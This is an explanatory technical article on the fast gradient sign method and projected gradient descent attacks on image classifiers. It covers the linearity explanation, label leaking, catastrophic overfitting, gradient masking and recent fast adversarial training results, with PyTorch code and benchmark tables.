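*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) gives a related proof for fully connected networks with two or more layers. It also points out that arguments from high-dimensional geometry can explain why adversarial examples are common, but not why FGSM finds them so easily. Near-linearity does explain this. However, all three proofs concern Euclidean gradient steps in untrained networks, and training may make the function considerably less linear.

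### How far the tangent is useful in trained networks

If a trained network's loss were linear throughout the allowed region, PGD would reach the same corner of that region from any starting point, as long as no gradient entry was zero. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random points around each image and found many separate maxima with similar loss values. The angles between these maxima were close to 90 degrees, and the loss dipped along the straight line from one to another.

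Some of the harmful perturbations had a negative inner product with the clean gradient, so under a linear approximation they should have lowered the loss. The overall correlation with the gradient also weakened as the budget grew. Following the gradient therefore misses some perturbations that fool a network, but it can still find one that works. Mądry and colleagues found that at smaller budgets the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to produce examples close to those from PGD.

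The accuracy curves give a rough idea of the range of epsilon over which the linear approximation is useful. On MNIST, FGSM causes more errors in the standard convolutional networks as epsilon rises to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, most of the damage to Manchingal's ResNet-50 occurs below about 2/255. At 8/255, FGSM misses many of the errors that PGD finds in the narrow ResNet of Mądry and colleagues. The linear approximation still gives a useful direction at 8/255, but often one far from the best.

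Some researchers measure linearity without running an attack. One measure, which *SORA* (2026) sets out in full, takes two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ within the epsilon limit and a random point $x_c = (1 - \alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b$ between them. It then compares the loss at $x_c$ with a straight-line interpolation:

$$E = \big(J(x_c) - (1 - \alpha)J(x_a) - \alpha J(x_b)\big)^2$$

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports this kind of error for 10,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. The average error was 0.00355 for a network with standard training and 0.0000186, about 190 times smaller, for one trained with a penalty on large gradients. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, the first network had 0% accuracy and the second had 51.58%.

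Part of the gap may come from the scale of the loss rather than how straight it is. Dividing a loss function by ten would reduce $E$ by a factor of 100 without making the function any straighter, and a gradient penalty does flatten the loss. Random points are also weak evidence about the FGSM direction, where Sotoudeh and Thakur found more bends.

*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) describes a test that is better suited to FGSM. It compares the actual score along the FGSM path with the tangent's prediction, up to twice the breaking epsilon. This function makes a similar comparison using the earlier script:

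```python
def margin_ratio(model, x, y, epsilon):
    """Actual change in the margin, divided by the tangent's prediction."""
    logits, sign = gradient_sign(model, x, y)
    moved = step(x, sign, epsilon)
    # The rival is the wrong label with the largest clean logit.
    rival = logits.scatter(1, y[:, None], float("-inf")).argmax(dim=1)

    def margin(images):
        z = model(images)
        return (z.gather(1, y[:, None]) - z.gather(1, rival[:, None])).squeeze(1)

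    start = x.detach().clone().requires_grad_(True)
    before = margin(start)
    (g,) = torch.autograd.grad(before.sum(), start)
    predicted = (g * (moved - x)).flatten(1).sum(dim=1)
    with torch.no_grad():
        return (margin(moved) - before) / predicted
```

Using the margin instead of the loss keeps the curvature of the softmax out of the comparison. A ratio of 1 means the tangent predicted the change exactly. If the tangent predicts a fall, a ratio of 0.4 means the margin fell by 40% of the predicted amount, and a negative ratio means it rose. The median over a batch is safer than the mean, because a predicted change close to zero can produce a very large ratio. Running the function at several epsilons shows how large epsilon can be before the tangent stops being reliable for a given network.

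### Does linearity cause the vulnerability?

For a linear classifier with two labels, the epsilon at which the attack changes the predicted label is the margin divided by $\|w\|_1$. This formula is exact because the classifier is linear, but the epsilon it gives can still be large.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) presents a linear classifier without adversarial examples. Its data are two classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the widest gap between two classes, on 5,000 images from each class. The SVM ignored the left half and gave the pixels in the right half nearly equal weights. To change the label, an attacker has to turn the right half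 mid-grey, which takes an epsilon of about 0.5 and makes the image look halfway between the classes to a person too.

Other linear classifiers are fragile because of where their decision boundary lies relative to the data. Suppose one input is +1 or −1 depending on the class, while a second input is always within 0.001 of zero. The linear scores $x_1$ and $x_1 + 20x_2$ then have the same sign on every image, since the extra term is at most 0.02 in size, so the two classifiers are equally accurate. For a typical image, flipping the sign of the first score takes a max-norm change of 1, but flipping the sign of the second takes only $1/21$, or about 0.048.

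A classifier can tilt its boundary towards a direction in which the data hardly vary, which brings the boundary close to every image with almost no effect on accuracy. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. They tested the idea by training linear SVMs on handwritten 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation. The angle between the weight vector and the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees with the weakest. With weak regularisation, smaller changes were enough to change how a digit was classified, and these changes looked more like noise. Linearity can't explain the difference because all seven classifiers were linear.

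Tanay and Griffin also dispute the argument that higher input dimension makes linear models more vulnerable, since a linear score can grow with the number of pixels just as the perturbation's effect does. When they enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the change needed to make an SVM misclassify 99% of them stayed at about 0.16 per pixel (root mean square). But the enlargement mostly interpolated existing pixels, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that deep networks became more vulnerable at higher resolutions. Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of boundary tilting, but they tested only linear classifiers.

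Robust networks tend to be more linear than ordinary ones, which is another difficulty for the causal claim. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found that adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature of the loss.

A bound in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) helps to explain this. Let $\gamma$ be the largest difference between the loss and its tangent anywhere within the epsilon limit. For any permitted change $\delta$, with $g$ the input gradient at the clean image,

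$$|J(x + \delta) - J(x)| \;\le\; |g \cdot \delta| + \gamma \;\le\; \epsilon\|g\|_1 + \gamma.$$

Making the loss more linear reduces $\gamma$, and making its gradient smaller reduces the other term. A nearly linear network can therefore be robust if its gradient is small, but it is vulnerable to a single-step attack if the gradient is large compared with the margin.

For the same reason, accuracy under FGSM is a poor measure of linearity. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) studies images altered so that models trained on them learn little that is useful, and it treats a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign that a network has become more linear. By that measure, adversarially trained networks would be less linear than ordinary ones, but direct measurements show that they are more linear.

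Recent papers propose causes other than near-linearity. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the high dimensionality of a network's "perceptual manifolds", roughly the sets of images it assigns to each class. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, an ordinary image network, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, so that experiment can't establish that superposition makes the network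 vulnerable.

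## What does accuracy under FGSM say about a model's robustness?

FGSM tries only one of the changes that epsilon allows for each image. If that change causes an error, the model isn't robust on that image, but if it doesn't, another allowed change still may. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, the share of images that the model would classify correctly under every allowed change.

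Accuracy under FGSM is an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy on the same images. A model that scores 95% under FGSM may have a worst-case accuracy anywhere from 0% to 95%, and some networks with that score fall to 0% under a stronger attack. A lower bound requires a proof that no permitted change causes an error. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that such proofs exist for small networks. For larger ones, researchers rely on attacks strong enough that their failure is good evidence of robustness.

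### Repeating the sign step

The usual way to strengthen FGSM is to take several smaller steps and compute a new gradient before each one. The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues starts at the clean image, $x^{(0)} = x$, and repeats

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has gone more than epsilon from its original value back to the nearest permitted value. PGD uses the same update but starts at a random point in the allowed region. Different starting points can lead to different errors, so an evaluation can run PGD several times and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds.

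Both attacks can reuse the functions from the script:

```python
def pgd(model, x, y, epsilon, alpha, steps, random_start=True):
    x = x.detach()
    moved = x
    if random_start:
        noise = torch.empty_like(x).uniform_(-epsilon, epsilon)
        moved = (x + noise).clamp(0, 1)
    for _ in range(steps):
        _, sign = gradient_sign(model, moved, y)       # at the current image
        moved = step(moved, sign, alpha)
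        moved = moved.clamp(x - epsilon, x + epsilon)  # stay within budget
    return moved
```

With different arguments, the function runs each of these attacks:

| Attack | Random start | Step size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | No | $\epsilon$ | 1 |
| Basic iterative method, 8/255 | No | 1/255 | 10 |
| PGD on MNIST, 0.3 | Yes | 0.01 | 40 or 100 |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Yes | 2/255 | 7 or 20 |

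The PGD settings come from Mądry and colleagues. On MNIST, a pixel that starts at one end of its permitted interval has to move 0.6 to reach the other end. Forty steps of 0.01 can move it only 0.4, while 100 steps are more than enough.

The CIFAR-10 section described an image that the model misclassifies under FGSM at 4/255 but not at 8/255, because the margin falls to −0.5 at 4/255 and then rises to 0.5 at 8/255. If the gradient reverses at the turning point, the basic iterative method moves back and forth between 4/255 and 5/255, where the margins are −0.5 and −0.25, so the image stays misclassified.

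An attack that runs 100 steps from each of 20 starting points is stronger than FGSM, but it takes 2,000 backward passes per image instead of one.

### How many errors FGSM misses

Mądry and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples and then attacked them with both FGSM and PGD. They used an epsilon of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
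| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

On MNIST, FGSM lowers accuracy by 3.2 points, about a third of the 9.5-point drop under the strongest PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, FGSM lowers accuracy by 31.2 points, about three quarters of the 41.5-point drop under PGD.

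FGSM can be far more misleading on networks with other kinds of training. Mądry and colleagues trained a narrow and a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked all six networks at 8/255:

| Network | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Unmodified | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Wide | Unmodified | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Narrow | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
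| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The wide network trained on FGSM examples has the highest accuracy under FGSM, but PGD fools it on every test image. The two networks trained on PGD examples are only 8 to 10 points more accurate under FGSM than under PGD. On MNIST at an epsilon of 0.3, a network trained on FGSM examples classified 99.9% of digits correctly under FGSM and none under PGD.

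Accuracy under PGD is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from different random starts reached similar losses, with no unusually high values even after 100,000 starts per image, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. More recent attacks do find more errors, usually lowering accuracy by a few percentage points.

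### Training on FGSM examples

Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current weights, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem justifies this division by showing that, for a smooth loss, an update that lowers the loss at the worst-case image also lowers the worst-case loss. ReLU networks don't meet the smoothness condition and no attack is certain to find the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the procedure worked in practice.

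Using FGSM for the inner problem means solving its linearised version. In the script's `train` function, the body of the inner loop becomes:

```python
x, y = x.to(device), y.to(device)
x_adv = fgsm(model, x, y, epsilon)           # attack the current weights
optimiser.zero_grad()
F.cross_entropy(model(x_adv), y).backward()  # train on the result
optimiser.step()
```

FGSM adds one forward and one backward pass per batch, so adversarial training with it takes about twice as long as standard training. With a $k$-step PGD attack, training takes about $k + 1$ times as long as standard training, which is why researchers keep returning to FGSM.

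Goodfellow and colleagues reported that this kind of training reduced MNIST error from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they measured the error with the same attack they had used in training, so the result doesn't show whether other attacks would still succeed.

Kurakin and colleagues tested this on ImageNet. They trained an Inception v3 network on batches that were half clean images and half single-step examples, each aimed at the label the network considered least likely. They drew epsilon at random for each example, because networks trained with one fixed epsilon became robust only to that value. At 8/255, the resulting network compared with a standard one as follows:

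| Attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step to the least likely label | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| The same attack, many steps | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 26.4% | 23.5% |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the errors from the single-step attack, but it hardly helped against attacks that take repeated steps. The adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against the basic iterative method.

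### When the attack gives away the answer

When Kurakin and colleagues trained the network on FGSM examples instead, the attack made images easier to classify, an effect they called label leaking. The network got 76.6% of clean images right, but 86.2% under FGSM at 2/255 and 88.7% at 8/255.

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation carries information about that label. Because a single sign step is also simple and predictable, the network can learn to recognise the pattern that goes with each label and use it to classify the image. This effect disappeared when the attack took several steps or didn't use the correct label. When training and testing both used least-likely-label steps, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% at an epsilon of 8/255.

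For this reason, Kurakin and colleagues recommend against testing robustness with attacks that use the true label. One alternative they suggest is to use the label that the model predicts for the clean image. The two labels differ only on images that the model misclassifies before the attack. The `sweep` function already leaves those images out of its count, so the accuracy it reports under attack can never exceed clean accuracy.

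That doesn't make the result trustworthy. The narrow ResNet trained on FGSM examples classifies 87.4% of clean images and 90.9% of attacked ones correctly. It must therefore classify at least 78.3% of the images correctly both with and without the attack, so `sweep` would report an accuracy between 78.3% and 87.4%, even though this network has no robustness to PGD.

Label leaking doesn't explain the early MNIST result. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier and found at most 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test digits.

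### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM examples often works at first and then fails within a single epoch (one pass through the training images). Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast Is Better Than Free*. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded it in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who monitored only FGSM accuracy would have thought training had suddenly succeeded.

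They also measured how similar the input gradient is at the clean image and at a random point nearby:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x J(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big), \qquad \eta_i \text{ uniform on } [-\epsilon, \epsilon]$$

The average of this cosine is called the gradient alignment. It is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the same epoch. Before the collapse, the loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM solved the inner problem almost as well as PGD.

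Such a collapse is possible because FGSM training computes the loss at only one point per image, at a fixed distance from the clean image. The network can lower the loss there by bending the loss surface, without lowering it anywhere else. *SORA* gives evidence of this bending in a collapsed network trained at 8/255, whose accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. Testing at several epsilons can therefore reveal a problem that would not show up in a test at the training epsilon alone.

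Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced a collapse even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained at an epsilon of 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small, noisy differences between neighbouring pixels. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

### Why a random start helps, and where it stops helping

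Wong and colleagues avoided the collapse at 8/255 by adding random noise to each image before the FGSM step and clipping the total change to epsilon. This is one-step PGD, which the `pgd` function runs with `steps=1`. They tested the trained networks with 50 steps of PGD from ten starting points. The third column below is the calculated root-mean-square change per pixel in the training images, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

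| Start | Step size | Typical change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 8.0/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 8.0/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Training on seven-step PGD examples with the same accelerated schedule gave 50.69%, but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

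Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps because it makes the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by modifying PGD training so that every pixel changed by exactly epsilon, as it does under FGSM. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so removing the variation in the size of the changes did not reduce robust accuracy.

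Their own explanation is that the random start makes the changes smaller. Noise often pushes a pixel against the direction of the step, so the pixel ends up short of the limit. For a step size $\alpha$ of at most $2\epsilon$, the typical change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}.$$

The linearised loss is more accurate over shorter distances, so FGSM solves the inner problem better. At $\alpha = 2\epsilon$, the step carries every pixel to the limit wherever it started, so the formula gives exactly $\epsilon$. This is the 16/255 row in the table, where the collapse returns. As a further check, Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the noise and shortened the FGSM step to 7/255. With early stopping, which selects a version of the network saved before any collapse, robust accuracy was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

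A random start stops helping once epsilon is large enough, as expected if the size of the change is what matters. With a step of $1.25\epsilon$, the typical change is $0.89\epsilon$. At a budget of 10/255, that is 8.9/255, which is more than the full 8/255 step that already causes a collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a robust accuracy of 0% at this budget. With early stopping, robust accuracy at 16/255 was only 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for training on ten-step PGD examples.

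But size can't be the whole explanation. A later method, N-FGSM, also prevents the collapse on CIFAR-10, even though its changes can exceed epsilon. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes it as using stronger noise and no clipping. *SORA* again emphasizes variety. The corner experiment doesn't rule out variety as an explanation for single-step training, because it used PGD, which finds the corners through several gradients.

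Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long as plain FGSM training, which removed much of FGSM's speed advantage. The penalty is unnecessary at small budgets, since all the methods they compared performed about equally well up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10.

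### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when changes within the budget can fool a model, but its input gradient is a poor guide to raising the loss. In the very confident models described earlier, this happens because the gradient rounds to zero. Catastrophic overfitting also causes masking. The gradient is then nonzero and autograd computes it correctly, but the loss curves so much that a full step along the gradient's signs doesn't help the attack.

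A useful test is to attack the model with examples made for a different network. An attacker who knows the model's own gradient should do at least as well as one who doesn't. In this table, Mądry and colleagues give the accuracy of four ResNets on FGSM examples with an epsilon of 8/255, computed from either the network's own gradient or the gradient of a separate standard-trained ResNet of the same width.

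| Network under attack | Training images | Own gradient | Other network's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | FGSM examples | 90.9% | 64.2% |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 95.1% | 53.7% |
| Narrow | PGD examples | 51.7% | 77.1% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 56.1% | 85.6% |

The networks trained on FGSM examples lose far more accuracy when the attack uses another network's gradient than when it uses their own, so their own gradients are masked. The networks trained on PGD examples show the expected pattern, losing more accuracy when the attack uses their own gradient.

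Adding a small random move before the FGSM step can still miss the problem. The wide FGSM-trained network kept 95.0% accuracy under that attack, but full PGD reduced it to 0.0% because later gradients, computed away from the clean image, were informative. PGD fails when the gradient is zero everywhere nearby, so an evaluation then needs an attack that doesn't use the model's gradient.

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists its components as APGD, FAB and Square Attack. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. Square Attack needs no gradient; it changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if all the attacks fail on it. If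 two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 images, with 25 in common, together they succeed on 55, so the combined accuracy can be much lower than the accuracy under any single attack.

### Fast adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to keep the cost of single-step training without the collapse. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them all on the same architecture for 100 epochs. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at the usual budget, each an average of three runs:

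| Training method | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% | 33 min |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 32 min |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% | 49 min |
| PGD | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 116 min |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 117 min |

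NuAT, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on nearby images, takes less than half as long as PGD training. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. NuAT is more accurate than the plain PGD row under both attacks. But compared with the last row, which uses a running average of the weights instead of their final values, NuAT is slightly more accurate under 50-step PGD and slightly less accurate under AutoAttack.

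Plain FGSM training scores 37.28% here instead of 0% because Pan and Yao keep the version of the network with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images, usually one from before the collapse. This choice also leaves clean accuracy at only 69.17%.

To find which images cause the collapse, Zhao and colleagues divided each training batch into four groups by the model's confidence and doubled the budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training withstood larger changes to the images the model was most confident about, but it was prone to collapse when the larger changes were made to the images it was least confident about, most of which it already misclassified. Their method therefore gives each image its own budget, between 4/255 and 12/255, which is smaller when the model is less confident.

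*SORA* proposes a training method of the same name that varies the step size instead. The method compares the slope of the loss along the sign direction before and after the step. Suppose the slope after a step of size $\alpha$ is a fraction $v$ of its starting value. If the loss is quadratic, it peaks at a distance of $\alpha/(1 - v)$. SORA keeps a running average of $v$ and sets the largest step for the next batch to $0.02/(1 - v)$, up to a limit of $2\epsilon$. At $v = 0.5$, this is about 10/255. Each pixel's step is then a random size up to that maximum. Computing the second slope adds almost no work, because the weight update already requires nearly all of that backward pass.

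Tests on less familiar data suggest that the collapse remains unsolved. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, *SORA* reports accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255 of 0.42% for FGSM training, 1.90% for N-FGSM and 35.54% for its own method. N-FGSM is stable on CIFAR-10, so success there doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. The baselines used the best settings from earlier work, and *SORA* reports that a search for better ones found none that worked well on PathMNIST without hurting results on other datasets.

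A simpler way to reduce computation is to train on unmodified images first and switch to adversarial training later. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cuts the computation needed for training by 8–25%.

### Reporting FGSM beside stronger attacks

Current papers rarely rely on FGSM alone. Zhao and colleagues report it next to the basic iterative method, PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack and two other attacks, while Pan and Yao leave it out entirely. The results that Zhao and colleagues give for eight earlier training methods on CIFAR-10 make it possible to see what the FGSM column adds:

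| Training method | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AWP | 65.86% | 55.20% | 49.46% |
| MART | 64.94% | 53.53% | 47.74% |
| GAT | 64.18% | 52.95% | 47.68% |
| FGSM-SDI | 63.60% | 50.34% | 46.31% |
| FGSM, random start | 62.00% | 45.96% | 42.80% |
| N-FGSM | 60.93% | 48.51% | 44.54% |
| "Free" training | 60.81% | 47.62% | 44.37% |
| GradAlign | 60.56% | 47.63% | 43.92% |

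Accuracy under FGSM is 16 to 19 points higher than under AutoAttack for all eight training methods. Seven of them rank in the same order under both attacks. The exception is FGSM training with a random start, which ranks fifth under FGSM but last under AutoAttack, and whose training attack is among the most similar to FGSM. FGSM can therefore roughly rank networks that haven't collapsed, but it may favour those trained on FGSM-like examples.

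Accuracy under FGSM is also a quick check for problems in training. If it exceeds clean accuracy, or rises while accuracy under PGD falls, that points to label leaking or catastrophic overfitting. The PGD result alone would show only that the network isn't robust.

Accuracy under PGD should be checked in a similar way. For ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, Pan and Yao report mean accuracy over three runs of 47.19% under 50-step PGD (standard deviation 8.82 points) and 32.46% under AutoAttack (standard deviation 25.27 points). If two of the runs were nearly identical, the third would have scored about 37% under 50-step PGD but only about 3% under AutoAttack. By the same calculation, it would have scored about 47% under ten-step PGD, the attack used to choose which version of the network to keep.
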